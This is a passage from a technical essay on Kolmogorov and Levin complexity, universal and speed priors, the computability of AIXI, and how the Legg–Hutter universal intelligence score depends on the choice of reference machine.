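where $\lesssim$ ignores logarithmic terms. The last term is the information that $D$ contains about the halting sequence $\mathcal{H}$, measured by how many bits shorter the description of $D$ becomes when $\mathcal{H}$ is available for free. *On the Conditional Complexity of Sets of Strings* gives one of the hidden terms explicitly: with $k = -\log_2 m(D)$, rounded up, *On the Conditional Complexity of Sets of Strings* (2019) has $k + 2K(k)$ on the right-hand side, plus a term for how exotic the set is.

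Levin was interested in inference, where $x$ is the hidden part of the world and $D$ is the set of all possibilities compatible with the observations. By Occam's razor, we should prefer the simplest members of $D$, but the complex ones might be so numerous that together they are far more probable. The bound shows that this can happen only if $D$ contains a great deal of information about the halting problem, and Levin holds that no process, natural or artificial, generates such sets. The set of complex million-bit strings would have to contain nearly a million bits of this information. Tossing coins to produce a few long strings easily makes a set with only complex members, but the set's total probability is also tiny, as expected from the complexity of its members.

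Finding a member quickly is a separate problem, because the program that stops at the first string on a list may run for a very long time before that string appears. For example, a short program can test the $n$-bit numbers in order and print the first prime, so some $n$-bit prime has a complexity of only about $\log_2 n$, apart from smaller terms. But the fastest deterministic method that Lu and Oliveira cite for constructing an $n$-bit prime takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, so the prime it constructs has a Levin complexity of at most $n/2 + O(\log n)$, or a little over 500 for 1,000 bits.

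Coin tosses find a prime much faster, since about one in 700 numbers of that size is prime and there are fast tests. But a prime found this way is random, so its complexity is close to 1,000 bits. The search that finds a simple prime may be slow. Levin says in a footnote that time-limited versions of such results often run into the difficulty of inverting one-way functions.

### Weighting hypotheses by K

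The universal mixture introduced earlier uses $K$ to weight whole hypotheses:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

where $\nu$ runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Although $Km$ and $-\log_2 M$ drift apart on streams of data, $\xi$ and $M$ agree up to a constant factor. One direction holds because $M$ is itself a hypothesis on the list, so $\xi(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(M)}M(x)$. For the other direction, consider the coin flips that the universal machine reads. They begin with a shortest description of $\nu$ with probability $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and the machine can then use the remaining flips to generate data with the probabilities that $\nu$ prescribes. Adding this up over all $\nu$ shows that $M(x)$ is at least a fixed fraction of $\xi(x)$.

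In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011), Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved that changing the universal machine gives the same family of priors as changing the weights in the mixture. Every prior $M$ defined by a universal machine therefore equals some mixture $\xi$ exactly, not just up to a constant factor, and every such mixture is the $M$ of some universal machine. They also showed that some lower semicomputable semimeasures dominate all the others up to a constant factor but are not in this family.

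The equivalence covers the probability of a data stream that doesn't depend on anyone's actions. For an agent, the programs on both sides must read the actions as well as the coin flips. With a fixed machine and the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, $M$ and $\xi$ also agree only to within a constant factor, so their predictions can differ after any finite amount of data. Both still approach the true probabilities if the data come from a computable distribution.

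The proof also requires the complete list of hypotheses, but Legg and Hutter's score sums only over computable environments. This leaves out $M$, which isn't computable, so the first step of the proof doesn't apply to their score.

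## How hard each measure is to compute

Counting running time makes a complexity measure computable. We can't compute $K(x)$, because we can't always tell whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually output $x$. We can compute $Kt(x)$ by giving each program a time limit. A program that contains the $n$-bit string $x$ has a Levin cost of about $n$, ignoring logarithmic terms, so a program $p$ that is still running after about $2^{n-|p|}$ steps can't have a lower cost. Running every program up to its limit takes exponential time, but it always finishes.

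For the same reason, the usual proof that $K$ is uncomputable does not work for $Kt$. Suppose a program could compute $K$. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a million. Specifying the number a million adds at most a few dozen bits, so the program would be a short description of a string that has no short description. Oliveira (2019), in *Randomness and Intractability in Kolmogorov Complexity*, points out that this argument fails for $Kt$. The search for a string with a Levin complexity of a million takes roughly $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps or more, and that running time alone adds about a million bits to the total, so there is no contradiction.

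### The arithmetical hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy is the standard scale for uncomputable quantities. It sorts yes-or-no questions by how many alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses they need in front of a condition that a program can check.

"Program $p$ halts" means that there is a number $t$ such that $p$ has halted after $t$ steps. A program can check any given $t$, so the question needs only one quantifier, "there is", which puts it in the class $\Sigma_1$. "Program $p$ never halts" needs only one "for every", so it belongs to $\Pi_1$. "Program $p$ prints infinitely many digits" means that for every $n$ there is a $t$ such that $p$ has printed $n$ digits after $t$ steps. This is a "for every" followed by a "there is", so the question belongs to $\Pi_2$. Questions with the opposite order belong to $\Sigma_2$, and each higher level adds one more alternating quantifier.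 A question belongs to $\Delta_n$ if it can be written in both the $\Sigma_n$ and $\Pi_n$ forms.

We place a numerical quantity $f$ on the scale by asking whether $f(x)$ is greater than a given fraction $q$. If this question is in $\Delta_1$, $f$ is computable. If it is in $\Sigma_1$, $f$ is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate it from below. If it is in $\Pi_1$, a program can approximate $f$ from above. If it is in $\Delta_2$, $f$ is limit-computable, and anything higher needs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about halting.

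| Quantity | Level | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ | $\Pi_1$ | Approximable from above, not computable |
| $m$ | $\Sigma_1$ | Lower semicomputable, not computable |
| $M$ | $\Sigma_1$ | Lower semicomputable, not computable |
| Predictions from $M$ | $\Delta_2$ | Limit-computable, not approximable from below or above |
| $Kt$ | $\Delta_1$ | Computable in exponential time |
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $\Delta_1$ | Computable in exponential time |
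| $S_{Kt}$ | $\Delta_1$ | Computable in doubly exponential time |
| AIXI | $\Delta_4$ as first defined; $\Delta_2$ for a near-optimal version | Never computable; limit-computable only after changes to the definition |

### Why a prediction is harder than a probability

Leike and Hutter show that predicting with $M$ is one level harder in the arithmetical hierarchy than approximating $M$ itself. The predicted probability of a 1 after the string $x$ is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$. This ratio can decrease as the approximations improve, even though the approximations of its numerator and denominator never do.

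Suppose the programs found so far for $x$ weigh 4 units in total (a unit might be $2^{-30}$), and those that continue with a 1 account for 2 of them, so the provisional prediction is 1/2. Then the search finds a program weighing 4 units that continues with a 0. This adds to the denominator but not the numerator, and the prediction falls to 2/8, or 1/4. Next it finds a program weighing 8 units that continues with a 1. This adds to both, and the prediction rises to 10/16. Since the numerator and denominator both converge, and the denominator's limit is above zero, their ratio converges too, so the prediction is limit-computable. But even when the provisional prediction is 10/16, the true one could be much lower, because the search may still find more programs that continue with a 0.

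That shows only that the obvious method fails. To rule out any other, Leike and Hutter consider sequences in which every bit appears twice in a row. Suppose a program could approximate $M$'s predictions from below. It could then be used to build a lower semicomputable hypothesis that gives the first bit of each pair the same probability as $M$ does, and gives probability 1 to the second bit repeating it. $M$ must give the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that such a hypothesis gives it, so the product of $M$'s probabilities for the second bits could never fall below that fraction. But an earlier theorem provides a sequence of doubled bits on which $M$'s probability for the second bit is below 1 by at least a fixed margin infinitely often. On that sequence the product goes to zero, which contradicts the bound.

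Small changes to $M$ can also make it harder to compute. Some programs print $x$ and then nothing more, so the predictions for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. Solomonoff rescaled the two predictions so that they sum to one, and the result is still limit-computable. Another fix is to exclude all programs with finite output. But whether a program prints forever is a $\Pi_2$ question, and Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines the resulting prior isn't limit-computable.

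### AIXI

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, weights every environment $\nu$ by $2^{-K(\nu)}$, updates on what it has seen, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, show that under the original definition, with rewards discounted over an endless future, it can be impossible for a program to approximate AIXI. Catt's (2022) argument in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that ever better approximations of AIXI will eventually lead to practical general intelligence, depends on such approximations being possible. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to two features of the definition.

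Ties between actions are one reason an agent can be harder to compute than the values it compares. If two actions have different values, good enough approximations will eventually separate them. If the values are equal, the approximations keep getting closer, and the agent can never tell from them whether the values are equal or just very close. Choosing exactly the best action therefore puts the agent one level above the values. Accepting any action within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best removes this extra level and reduces reward very little.

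The other is that the original formula counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever, even though AIXI's hypotheses include environments that may stop producing observations. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another earns 0.01, after which the environment continues forever but gives no further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second action. An alternative formula counts every reward received, whether or not the environment later ends. The unnormalised expected reward can then only grow as the agent looks further ahead, so the value is again a ratio of two quantities that a program can approximate from below. With both changes, AIXI is limit-computable.

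No choice of universal machine makes AIXI computable, however. If AIXI were computable, there would be a computable environment that simulates it, gives no reward as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and gives a reward of 1 at every step once the agent deviates. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. Because this environment has a positive weight $w$ and is always consistent with what AIXI observes, AIXI would value deviating at $w$ or more. It would therefore deviate from its own policy, contradicting the assumption that it is computable. The difficulty comes from the prior rather than from planning, since a program can find a near-optimal policy in a single known environment that is computable and never ends.

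### How long the speed priors take

A program computes $S_{\text{Fast}}$ by running the phases that define it and adding up their contributions until the rest is negligible. Filan and colleagues show that the contributions remaining after $k$ phases total at most $2^{-k}$. For a string $x$ of $n$ bits, $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$ is at least about $2^{-2n}$, because there is always a program that contains $x$ outright. So a little over $2n$ phases are enough for any fixed percentage accuracy, and they take about $2^{2n}$ steps, ignoring smaller factors. For 20 bits, this is on the order of $10^{14}$ steps.

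The same method is far slower for $S_{Kt}$. After $k$ phases, we still haven't counted the programs longer than $k$ bits. We know only that reading a program takes at least one step per bit, which limits their total contribution to about $1/k$. To bring $1/k$ well below $S_{Kt}(x)$, which may be as small as about $2^{-n}$, we need more than $2^n$ phases, and each phase takes about twice as long as the last. For the same 20 bits, that means millions of phases and a number of steps with hundreds of thousands of digits. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ avoids this because it counts length twice, so long programs quickly become negligible.

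These are upper limits for one method, and Filan and colleagues leave open how far a better method could lower them. But they prove that no method can approximate either prior in polynomial time. If an approximation to $S_{Kt}$ ran in polynomial time, we could use it to generate a sequence by always choosing the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. $S_{Kt}$ would then be wrong about every bit. But the sequence would take only polynomial time to compute, and $S_{Kt}$ makes very few errors on such sequences.

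Both priors take less time to compute when some program $p$ prints the sequence in polynomial time. Along such a sequence, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ also takes polynomial time, and $S_{Kt}$ takes exponential time. The polynomial bound for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is of limited practical use because the number of steps includes a factor of $2^{2|p|}$, which doesn't grow with the data but is $2^{200}$ for a program of 100 bits.

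### What the speed priors lose in prediction

In exchange for being computable, the speed priors give up some accuracy. Suppose that each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and compare a predictor that uses the prior $S$ with an informed predictor that knows the true source $\mu$. If the informed predictor's expected loss over $n$ steps is $L_n$, the other predictor's extra loss is at most

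$$2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_n D_n}, \qquad D_n = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{S(x_{1:n})}\right]$$

The divergence $D_n$ measures how much less probability the prior gives to the first $n$ bits than the true source does. When the prior is $M$ and the source is computable, $D_n$ stays below a constant that doesn't depend on $n$. For the prior $S_{Kt}$, Filan and colleagues prove that $D_n$ grows at most in proportion to $\log n$ if the source is estimable in polynomial time. This means that a polynomial-time program can compute the probability of any string to within a constant factor.

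The logarithm comes from the running time. For such a source, a string $x$ has a program of about $-\log_2 \mu(x)$ bits that runs in polynomial time. $S_{Kt}$ divides the program's weight by its running time, so it gives $x$ at least $\mu(x)$ divided by a polynomial. The logarithm of that polynomial is proportional to $\log n$. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the informed predictor always predicts heads and makes about 100,000 errors in a million tosses. The constant of proportionality depends on the source, but if it were one, $D_n$ would be about 14 and $S_{Kt}$ would make at most about 2,400 more errors.

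For $S_{\text{Fast}}$ the same argument gives only $\mu(x)^2$ divided by a polynomial, because length counts twice. The bound on the divergence then includes the entropy of the data, meaning their randomness in bits. A deterministic sequence has zero entropy, so if it is computable in polynomial time, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ also makes at most $O(\log n)$ errors. For fair coin tosses the entropy is $n$ bits, so the bound grows as fast as the data and is useless.

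Calculating the divergence more tightly won't help, because it grows in proportion to $n$. A patternless string of $n$ bits has an $S_{\text{Fast}}$ of only about $2^{-2n}$, while a fair coin produces it with probability $2^{-n}$. This doesn't prove that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ predicts random sources badly. Squaring probabilities distorts them but preserves their order, so $S_{\text{Fast}}$ might still assign heads the higher probability when a coin is biased towards heads, and be wrong only where the exact odds matter. Filan and colleagues suspected in 2016 that no bound like the one for $S_{Kt}$ holds for $S_{\text{Fast}}$, but they left the question open, and it appears to remain so.

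### How hard is Kt?

Complexity theorists widely believe that computing $Kt$ takes more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, call this a longstanding open problem, as does *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), which shows that a deterministic learning algorithm sufficiently faster than brute force would settle it. The best unconditional result for $Kt$ itself, proved in *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity* (Brandt, 2024), is only that no deterministic algorithm can decide in linear time whether $Kt(x)$ is below a given threshold. Brandt also notes that the known barriers, which explain why many proof techniques fail on similar problems, don't apply here.

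Theorists know more about variants of $Kt$ whose programs have extra powers. For $rKt$, where programs may toss coins, Lu and Oliveira describe a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, can reliably separate strings of very low complexity from those of nearly maximal complexity. One step of the proof relies on randomised computation, and nobody has found a deterministic replacement for it. Goldberg and colleagues prove an exponential lower bound for a variant in which a program may guess, provided that after every guess it either outputs $x$ or reports failure.

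There is strong evidence that $Kt$ is hard to compute. Liu and Pass (2023), in *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP*, cite a theorem by Eric Allender and colleagues that small circuits can compute $Kt$ only if small circuits can solve every problem solvable in exponential time. Hardly anyone expects small circuits to be that powerful, but no one has proved that they aren't.

Cryptography provides a second reason. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when a version of $K$ with a fixed polynomial time limit is hard to compute for random strings. The hardness condition is mild, requiring only that every efficient algorithm fail on at least $1/p(n)$ of the strings of length $n$, for some fixed polynomial $p$. The later paper extends the result to $Kt$, with two theorems that differ in what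 counts as a failure.

- If the algorithm may give wrong answers without noticing, $Kt$ is hard on average exactly when there are functions that are one-way for infinitely many input lengths.
- If the algorithm must say "don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer, $Kt$ is hard on average exactly when randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve every exponential-time problem.

The second condition is much weaker than the assumptions cryptographers normally make. If hardness in the second sense implied hardness in the first, cryptographers could base a form of cryptography on the second condition. Liu and Pass show that proving this implication would also prove that P ≠ NP.

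For random strings, the difficulty lies mostly in finding the best program rather than in running it. An $n$-bit string has a Levin complexity of at most about $n$, so if its best program takes $T$ steps, that program is at least $\log_2 T$ bits shorter than this maximum. Up to a constant factor, only about one string in $T$ has a program that short, so the best program is fast for nearly all strings. Separating very simple strings from complex ones is hard for a different reason. For $rKt$, Lu and Oliveira attribute that hardness entirely to the time it takes to run a single program.

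For a random string of length $n$, guessing that $Kt$ is about $n$ is also nearly always right to within a few multiples of $\log n$. The average-case results concern this remaining error. It matters to a definition that uses $2^{-Kt}$ as a weight, because an error of $\log_2 n$ bits changes the weight by a factor of $n$.

### Predictors outside their own hypotheses

The proofs that AIXI is uncomputable and that the speed priors are slow use the same trick of simulating the predictor and then doing the opposite of what it predicts. The trick also works against $M$. Suppose a predictor succeeds on every sequence in some class. If simulating it and doing the opposite produced another sequence in that class, the predictor would fail on that sequence, which is a contradiction. So an ideal predictor for a class usually lies outside it. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with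 Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) cites a proof by Solomonoff that *any* distribution with $M$'s error guarantee for all computable sources must be uncomputable. Replacing $M$ with a prior that is easier to compute therefore moves the mismatch between predictor and class to a lower level of computational difficulty, but doesn't remove it.

A smaller class of sources allows a faster predictor. Filan and colleagues compare $S_{Kt}$ with Vladimir Vovk's 1989 method, which puts a polynomial time limit on the sources. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time, but the user has to choose the limit before seeing any data, and the predictor has no guarantee for sources that need a larger polynomial.

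The mismatch matters when agents interact, but it is harmless for a predictor that only observes the weather, because the weather doesn't contain a copy of the predictor. AIXI's hypotheses are lower semicomputable environments, and an environment that contains a second AIXI generally isn't one of them. Each agent would then give zero prior probability to its actual environment, and the convergence theorems wouldn't apply. Game theorists call the missing condition a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's prior gives positive probability to what is actually happening.

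*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* tries to satisfy this condition with agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each of their hypotheses is a whole universe that includes the agent itself. To include such universes in the prior, the paper uses a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may consult the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases, so that the program does each thing half the time. With this oracle, the prior covers all computable universes as well as those that contain such agents, and the agents can form consistent predictions of one another.

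The complexity weighting also leads these agents to treat their own choices as evidence about what other agents will choose. A universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated agents, because the second copy needs almost no extra code. The prior therefore gives more weight to universes in which other agents resemble the agent making the prediction. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can have reason to cooperate, whereas defection is the standard game-theoretic choice. The weighting does not make these agents easier to compute, because they still need a reflective oracle, which no ordinary program can implement.

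## Scoring an agent by its success across all computable environments

In symbols, the Legg–Hutter score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the class of computable environments and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the policy's value, or expected total reward, in the environment $\mu$. Researchers still use the score as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes it as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as the upper bound.

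### The class, the reward and the weight

The class $E$ contains every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. The class of all probability rules is larger, but most of those rules have no finite description, so no computer could test an agent on them. As *Universal Intelligence* explains, an environment in $E$ can still be random. For example, a short program can compute the odds of a fair coin flip, even though no program can predict the result.

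The total reward in each environment is at most one, so $V_\mu^\pi$ lies between 0 and 1 and an environment can't count for more just because it has more rounds. The weights add up to at most one by Kraft's inequality, so the overall score also lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter justify the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ with a story. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" For the first 12 notes, a player who says "yes" gets the note. A sensible player would therefore say "yes" to the 13th, but this time the questioner shoots players who do. A player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter want the sensible player to score higher, and the weights produce this result on average, because a game in which the pattern continues has a shorter program, and so more weight, than one with an exception at note 13.

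An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which can be very different from its difficulty. For example, an environment may have a very long set of rules but give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which makes it complex but trivially easy.

A specialist gets a low score. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays chess very well, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action earned reward after each observation will outscore Deep Blue, because the learner picks up simple regularities in many environments.

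### Why AIXI comes out on top

The score $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's expected reward in an environment drawn at random, with probability equal to its weight, when the agent isn't told which environment it is in. If the weights add up to less than one, the remaining probability goes to an outcome with zero reward.

AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises expected reward under the same weights over environments that the score uses. This result follows almost directly from AIXI's definition, so it isn't independent evidence that the score measures intelligence. It also requires AIXI and the score to use the same universal machine, a condition that *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes explicit.

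### Three environments and two agents

Suppose only three environments matter. One is the coin game, with payoffs scaled down to total at most one. The other two come from Legg and Hutter. In the alternation game, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In the slide game, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one.

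The "rememberer" stores its past actions but considers only the next reward. The "planner" considers two steps ahead but does not store the action it just took. The complexities and values below are invented.

| Environment | $K$ on machine $U$ | $K$ on machine $U'$ | Rememberer's value | Planner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alternation | 12 | 14 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
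| Slide | 14 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Rememberer's score** | 11.8 | 9.7 | | |
| **Planner's score** | 10.9 | 12.1 | | |

Weights and scores are in units of $2^{-14}$. On $U$, the coin game has weight 16, alternation 4 and the slide 1, so the rememberer scores $8 + 3.6 + 0.2 = 11.8$. On $U'$, alternation and the slide swap weights, and the planner has the top score.

A difference of less than two bits is enough to reverse the ranking. The rememberer scores 0.4 higher than the planner on alternation but 0.7 lower on the slide, so it leads only if alternation weighs more than 1.75 times as much as the slide. The planner is therefore more intelligent if the two environments are equally complex, but the rememberer is more intelligent if alternation is one bit simpler, because that gives alternation twice the weight.

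### What the invariance theorem leaves open

The complexities assigned by the two machines never differ by more than two bits, which is consistent with the invariance theorem. A machine constant of $c$ bits in $K$ can change each weight by a factor of up to $2^c$. Changing every weight by the same factor would preserve the ranking, but here one weight fell to a quarter of its original value while another quadrupled.

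Each agent's score can rise or fall by a factor of up to $2^c$, so an agent is certain to stay ahead of another only if its score is more than $2^{2c}$ times as large. But the ratio between two scores is limited, because $E$ includes an environment that gives every agent a total reward of one regardless of what it does. If that environment has a complexity of 20 bits, every agent scores between $2^{-20}$ and 1, so no score can be more than $2^{20}$ times another. Once $c$ reaches 10 bits, then, the theorem doesn't guarantee the ranking of any pair of agents, and ten bits is very little for a program that has to imitate another computer.

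The theorem is more useful for predicting a computable sequence, where a change of machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, which becomes negligible as the data grow. The score contains nothing that grows in this way. (Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence $g$ is a difference between complexities, with no exponential, so a change of machine shifts it by at most a constant number of bits.)

### A machine for any favourite

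In 2006, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter wrote that because the constant doesn't depend on the environment, one can simply pick a universal machine and fix it. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed what can go wrong. Choose any environment, say chess, and build a machine that treats programs as follows:

- If the program is the single bit 1, the machine runs chess.
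- If it starts with between 1 and 20 zeros and then a 1, the machine runs forever and produces nothing.
- If it starts with 21 zeros, the machine discards them and runs the rest as the ordinary machine $U$ would.

This machine is universal, since it can run anything that $U$ can with 21 extra bits. But chess now has a complexity of one bit and a weight of 1/2, while all other environments together weigh at most $2^{-21}$, less than one part in two million. An agent's score is therefore almost exactly half its value at chess. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter used as their example of narrowness, becomes almost maximally intelligent by this measure.

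AIXI can also score lower than another agent. Hibbard describes an environment that contains a table of AIXI's first $n$ actions, gives no reward for those actions, and gives the other agent full reward. AIXI isn't computable, but a finite table of its actions is, so the environment is in $E$. If a machine gives this environment half the weight, the other agent can score higher under that machine than the AIXI defined with the ordinary machine.

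### The fear of hell

Hibbard deliberately chose a complexity measure that skews the score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, also chose a skewed prior for AIXI itself. Their version of the score has the same structure, but it discounts rewards and covers a wider class of environments.

Take any computable policy, such as "always press button 1". Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments, and build a new environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent presses button 1. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives it zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The new prior is

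$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. This still counts as universal, because it gives every environment a positive weight.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI starts out about 99 per cent sure that pressing any button other than button 1 leads to hell. The expected value of pressing another button is therefore at most about 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the remaining one per cent of the prior assigns it the maximum value. AIXI keeps pressing button 1 as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

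Experience doesn't help, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions for an agent that presses only button 1. A comment on the LessWrong post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* notes that AIXI would soon find out the prior was wrong if it also made false predictions about the rewards for obeying. The comment's example is an AIXI that keeps printing "I am stupid" for a very long time.

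Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and draw several conclusions from it:

- For any score, some AIXI with a different prior comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible result.
- For any AIXI, some score gives it almost zero while another policy gets almost one.
- For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some score ranks it within a hair of the maximum.

These dogmatic machines are close to ordinary ones by the usual standard, which is how many extra bits one machine needs to imitate another. The dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary machine with about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, or seven bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary machine needs a description of itself, the policy and $\varepsilon$, which is also short if the policy is simple.

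Prediction doesn't have this problem because a predictor sees the right answer even when it guesses wrong, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it took. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, but it may never learn that a different policy would do better.

### Replacing K in the score

An environment $\mu$ can be weighted by the total probability of all programs that produce it, instead of by $2^{-K(\mu)}$. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) makes this change because a tester can then draw environments with the right probabilities by tossing coins to write programs. The change can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that on machine $U$ the slide game has eight programs of 14 bits, while the other two games have one short program each. The slide game's weight rises from 1 unit to 8, and the planner overtakes the rememberer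 by 17.2 to 13.2, even though the machine is the same.

Hibbard's chess machine works just as well with the sum, because all the programs that start with 21 zeros still have a total probability of only $2^{-21}$. The sum also makes it easier to build a machine on which all agents score the same. Hibbard wanted such a machine but found it hard to build for $K$, which counts only one program per behaviour. Leike and Hutter later built one for the sum, for agents that care only about their first $m$ steps. Every program on their machine starts with $m$ extra bits, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions before the environment receives them. For each program that passes an action on unchanged, there is an equally long one that swaps it, so the agent's choices don't affect its score and every policy is optimal.

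Legg and Hutter suggest replacing $K$ with a computable measure that also penalizes running time, such as Levin complexity ($Kt$) or the speed prior. An environment that never ends has no total running time, so a definition has to count something else, such as steps per round. Under $Kt$, the weight of a 30-bit environment that needs $2^{40}$ steps per round then drops from $2^{-30}$ to $2^{-70}$. The drawback is that a realistic weather simulation is also slow, so it loses weight relative to toy games.

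The penalty applies only to the environment's computing time, not the agent's, so a gigantic lookup table scores as well as a clever agent with the same behaviour. This fits Legg and Hutter's view that efficiency isn't part of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

The machine can still be rigged under a speed prior. If chess takes 1,000 steps a round, the chess machine gives chess a weight of $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{1000}$. The other environments together still get at most $2^{-21}$, about a thousandth of that. Adding more zeros makes their share arbitrarily small.

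The dogmatic prior still works under $S_{Kt}$ if the trap is set separately in each environment, which avoids the extremely slow task of imitating a whole universal mixture. Suppose the machine reads "1" followed by a program $p$ as "run $p$, but send the agent to hell if it ever presses anything except button 1", and reads seven zeros followed by $p$ as plain $p$. Checking which button the agent pressed takes almost no time. Even if it doubled the running time, the trapped version of each environment would outweigh the plain version by 32 to 1, and an agent with this prior would keep pressing button 1 as long as it expected more than about 3% of the maximum reward from doing so.

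The choice of machine matters even more under $Kt$. Legg and Hutter note that $Kt$ keeps the invariance property of $K$ only among machines that can simulate one another in linear time.

### Three ways to limit the damage

The most direct reply is to restrict the machine. Legg and Hutter propose limiting the size of its instruction table, and expect that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. A size limit would exclude a machine with the rules of chess built in, but it wouldn't pick out a single machine, and the choice between reasonable machines matters for weaker agents. Legg and Veness note that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp favours environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog favours those that are easy to describe with logical rules. One could also require every acceptable machine to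 have a short translation to and from some reference machine, but Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. They also describe how Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by letting machines simulate one another at random and looking for a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists.

Another option is to use a finite set of environments, and Hibbard considers machines with a limited number of internal states. In an infinite set, the weights have to shrink towards zero as environments get more complex, whereas a finite set allows the more complex ones to count for more. Hibbard thinks there is a case for this, because each environment in a test serves as a question, and those with longer programs tend to be harder.

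Equal weighting fails, however. Hibbard proves that if no environment ever returns to an earlier state, and all environments with the same number of states count equally, then every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. For each environment that gives a high reward for an action in some state, there is another that is identical except that it gives a low reward for that action. The agent passes through that state only once, so it cannot know beforehand which of the two environments it is in. A useful score therefore has to give more weight to environments in which the past helps predict the future. Hibbard suggests using programs of limited length in an ordinary numerical programming language, because the physical world is largely numerical. This seems sensible, but it is openly a choice about which world the agent should be good at.

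The remaining reply is to let agents train before the test. Legg and Veness say that AIXI would then score highly on any machine. There is a good argument for this in the case of prediction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the machine matters only for short sequences, and that putting existing knowledge in front of the data makes every sequence long. But a dogmatic AIXI left to train itself would press only button 1. To learn what the other buttons do, it would have to be forced to press them or made to explore.

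Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent with an added exploration rule, whose average performance eventually approaches the best still possible in its situation, regardless of its machine. However, the rule sometimes makes it take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap, because once it can't escape, doing as well as possible is easy. Training corrects the agent's prior but doesn't change the weights in the score, so the rememberer and the planner, whose limits are built in, would still swap places.

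### Bennett's objection to program length

Some critics reject the preference for simplicity altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but objects to using Occam's razor to justify the weights. Bennett (2023) argues more specifically, in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, that a program's success in an environment depends on the interpreter that runs it. The same program behaves differently under a different interpreter, so a claim about the program alone has no objective content. Bennett (2025) summarizes the objection in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* by saying that complexity is a property of form, while intelligence should depend on function.

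This objection does not apply to how the Legg–Hutter score represents the agent, because the score treats a policy purely as behaviour, which already includes the interpreter's effect. However, the weights it gives to environments do depend on the choice of interpreter, as does the prior inside AIXI.

Bennett proposes "weakness" as an alternative to simplicity. The definition uses a finite vocabulary of facts that can be true or false. A statement is a set of facts that can all be true together, and its weakness is the number of statements that contain it, counting itself. Among the policies that fit the examples so far, the learner should pick the weakest, which rules out the least.

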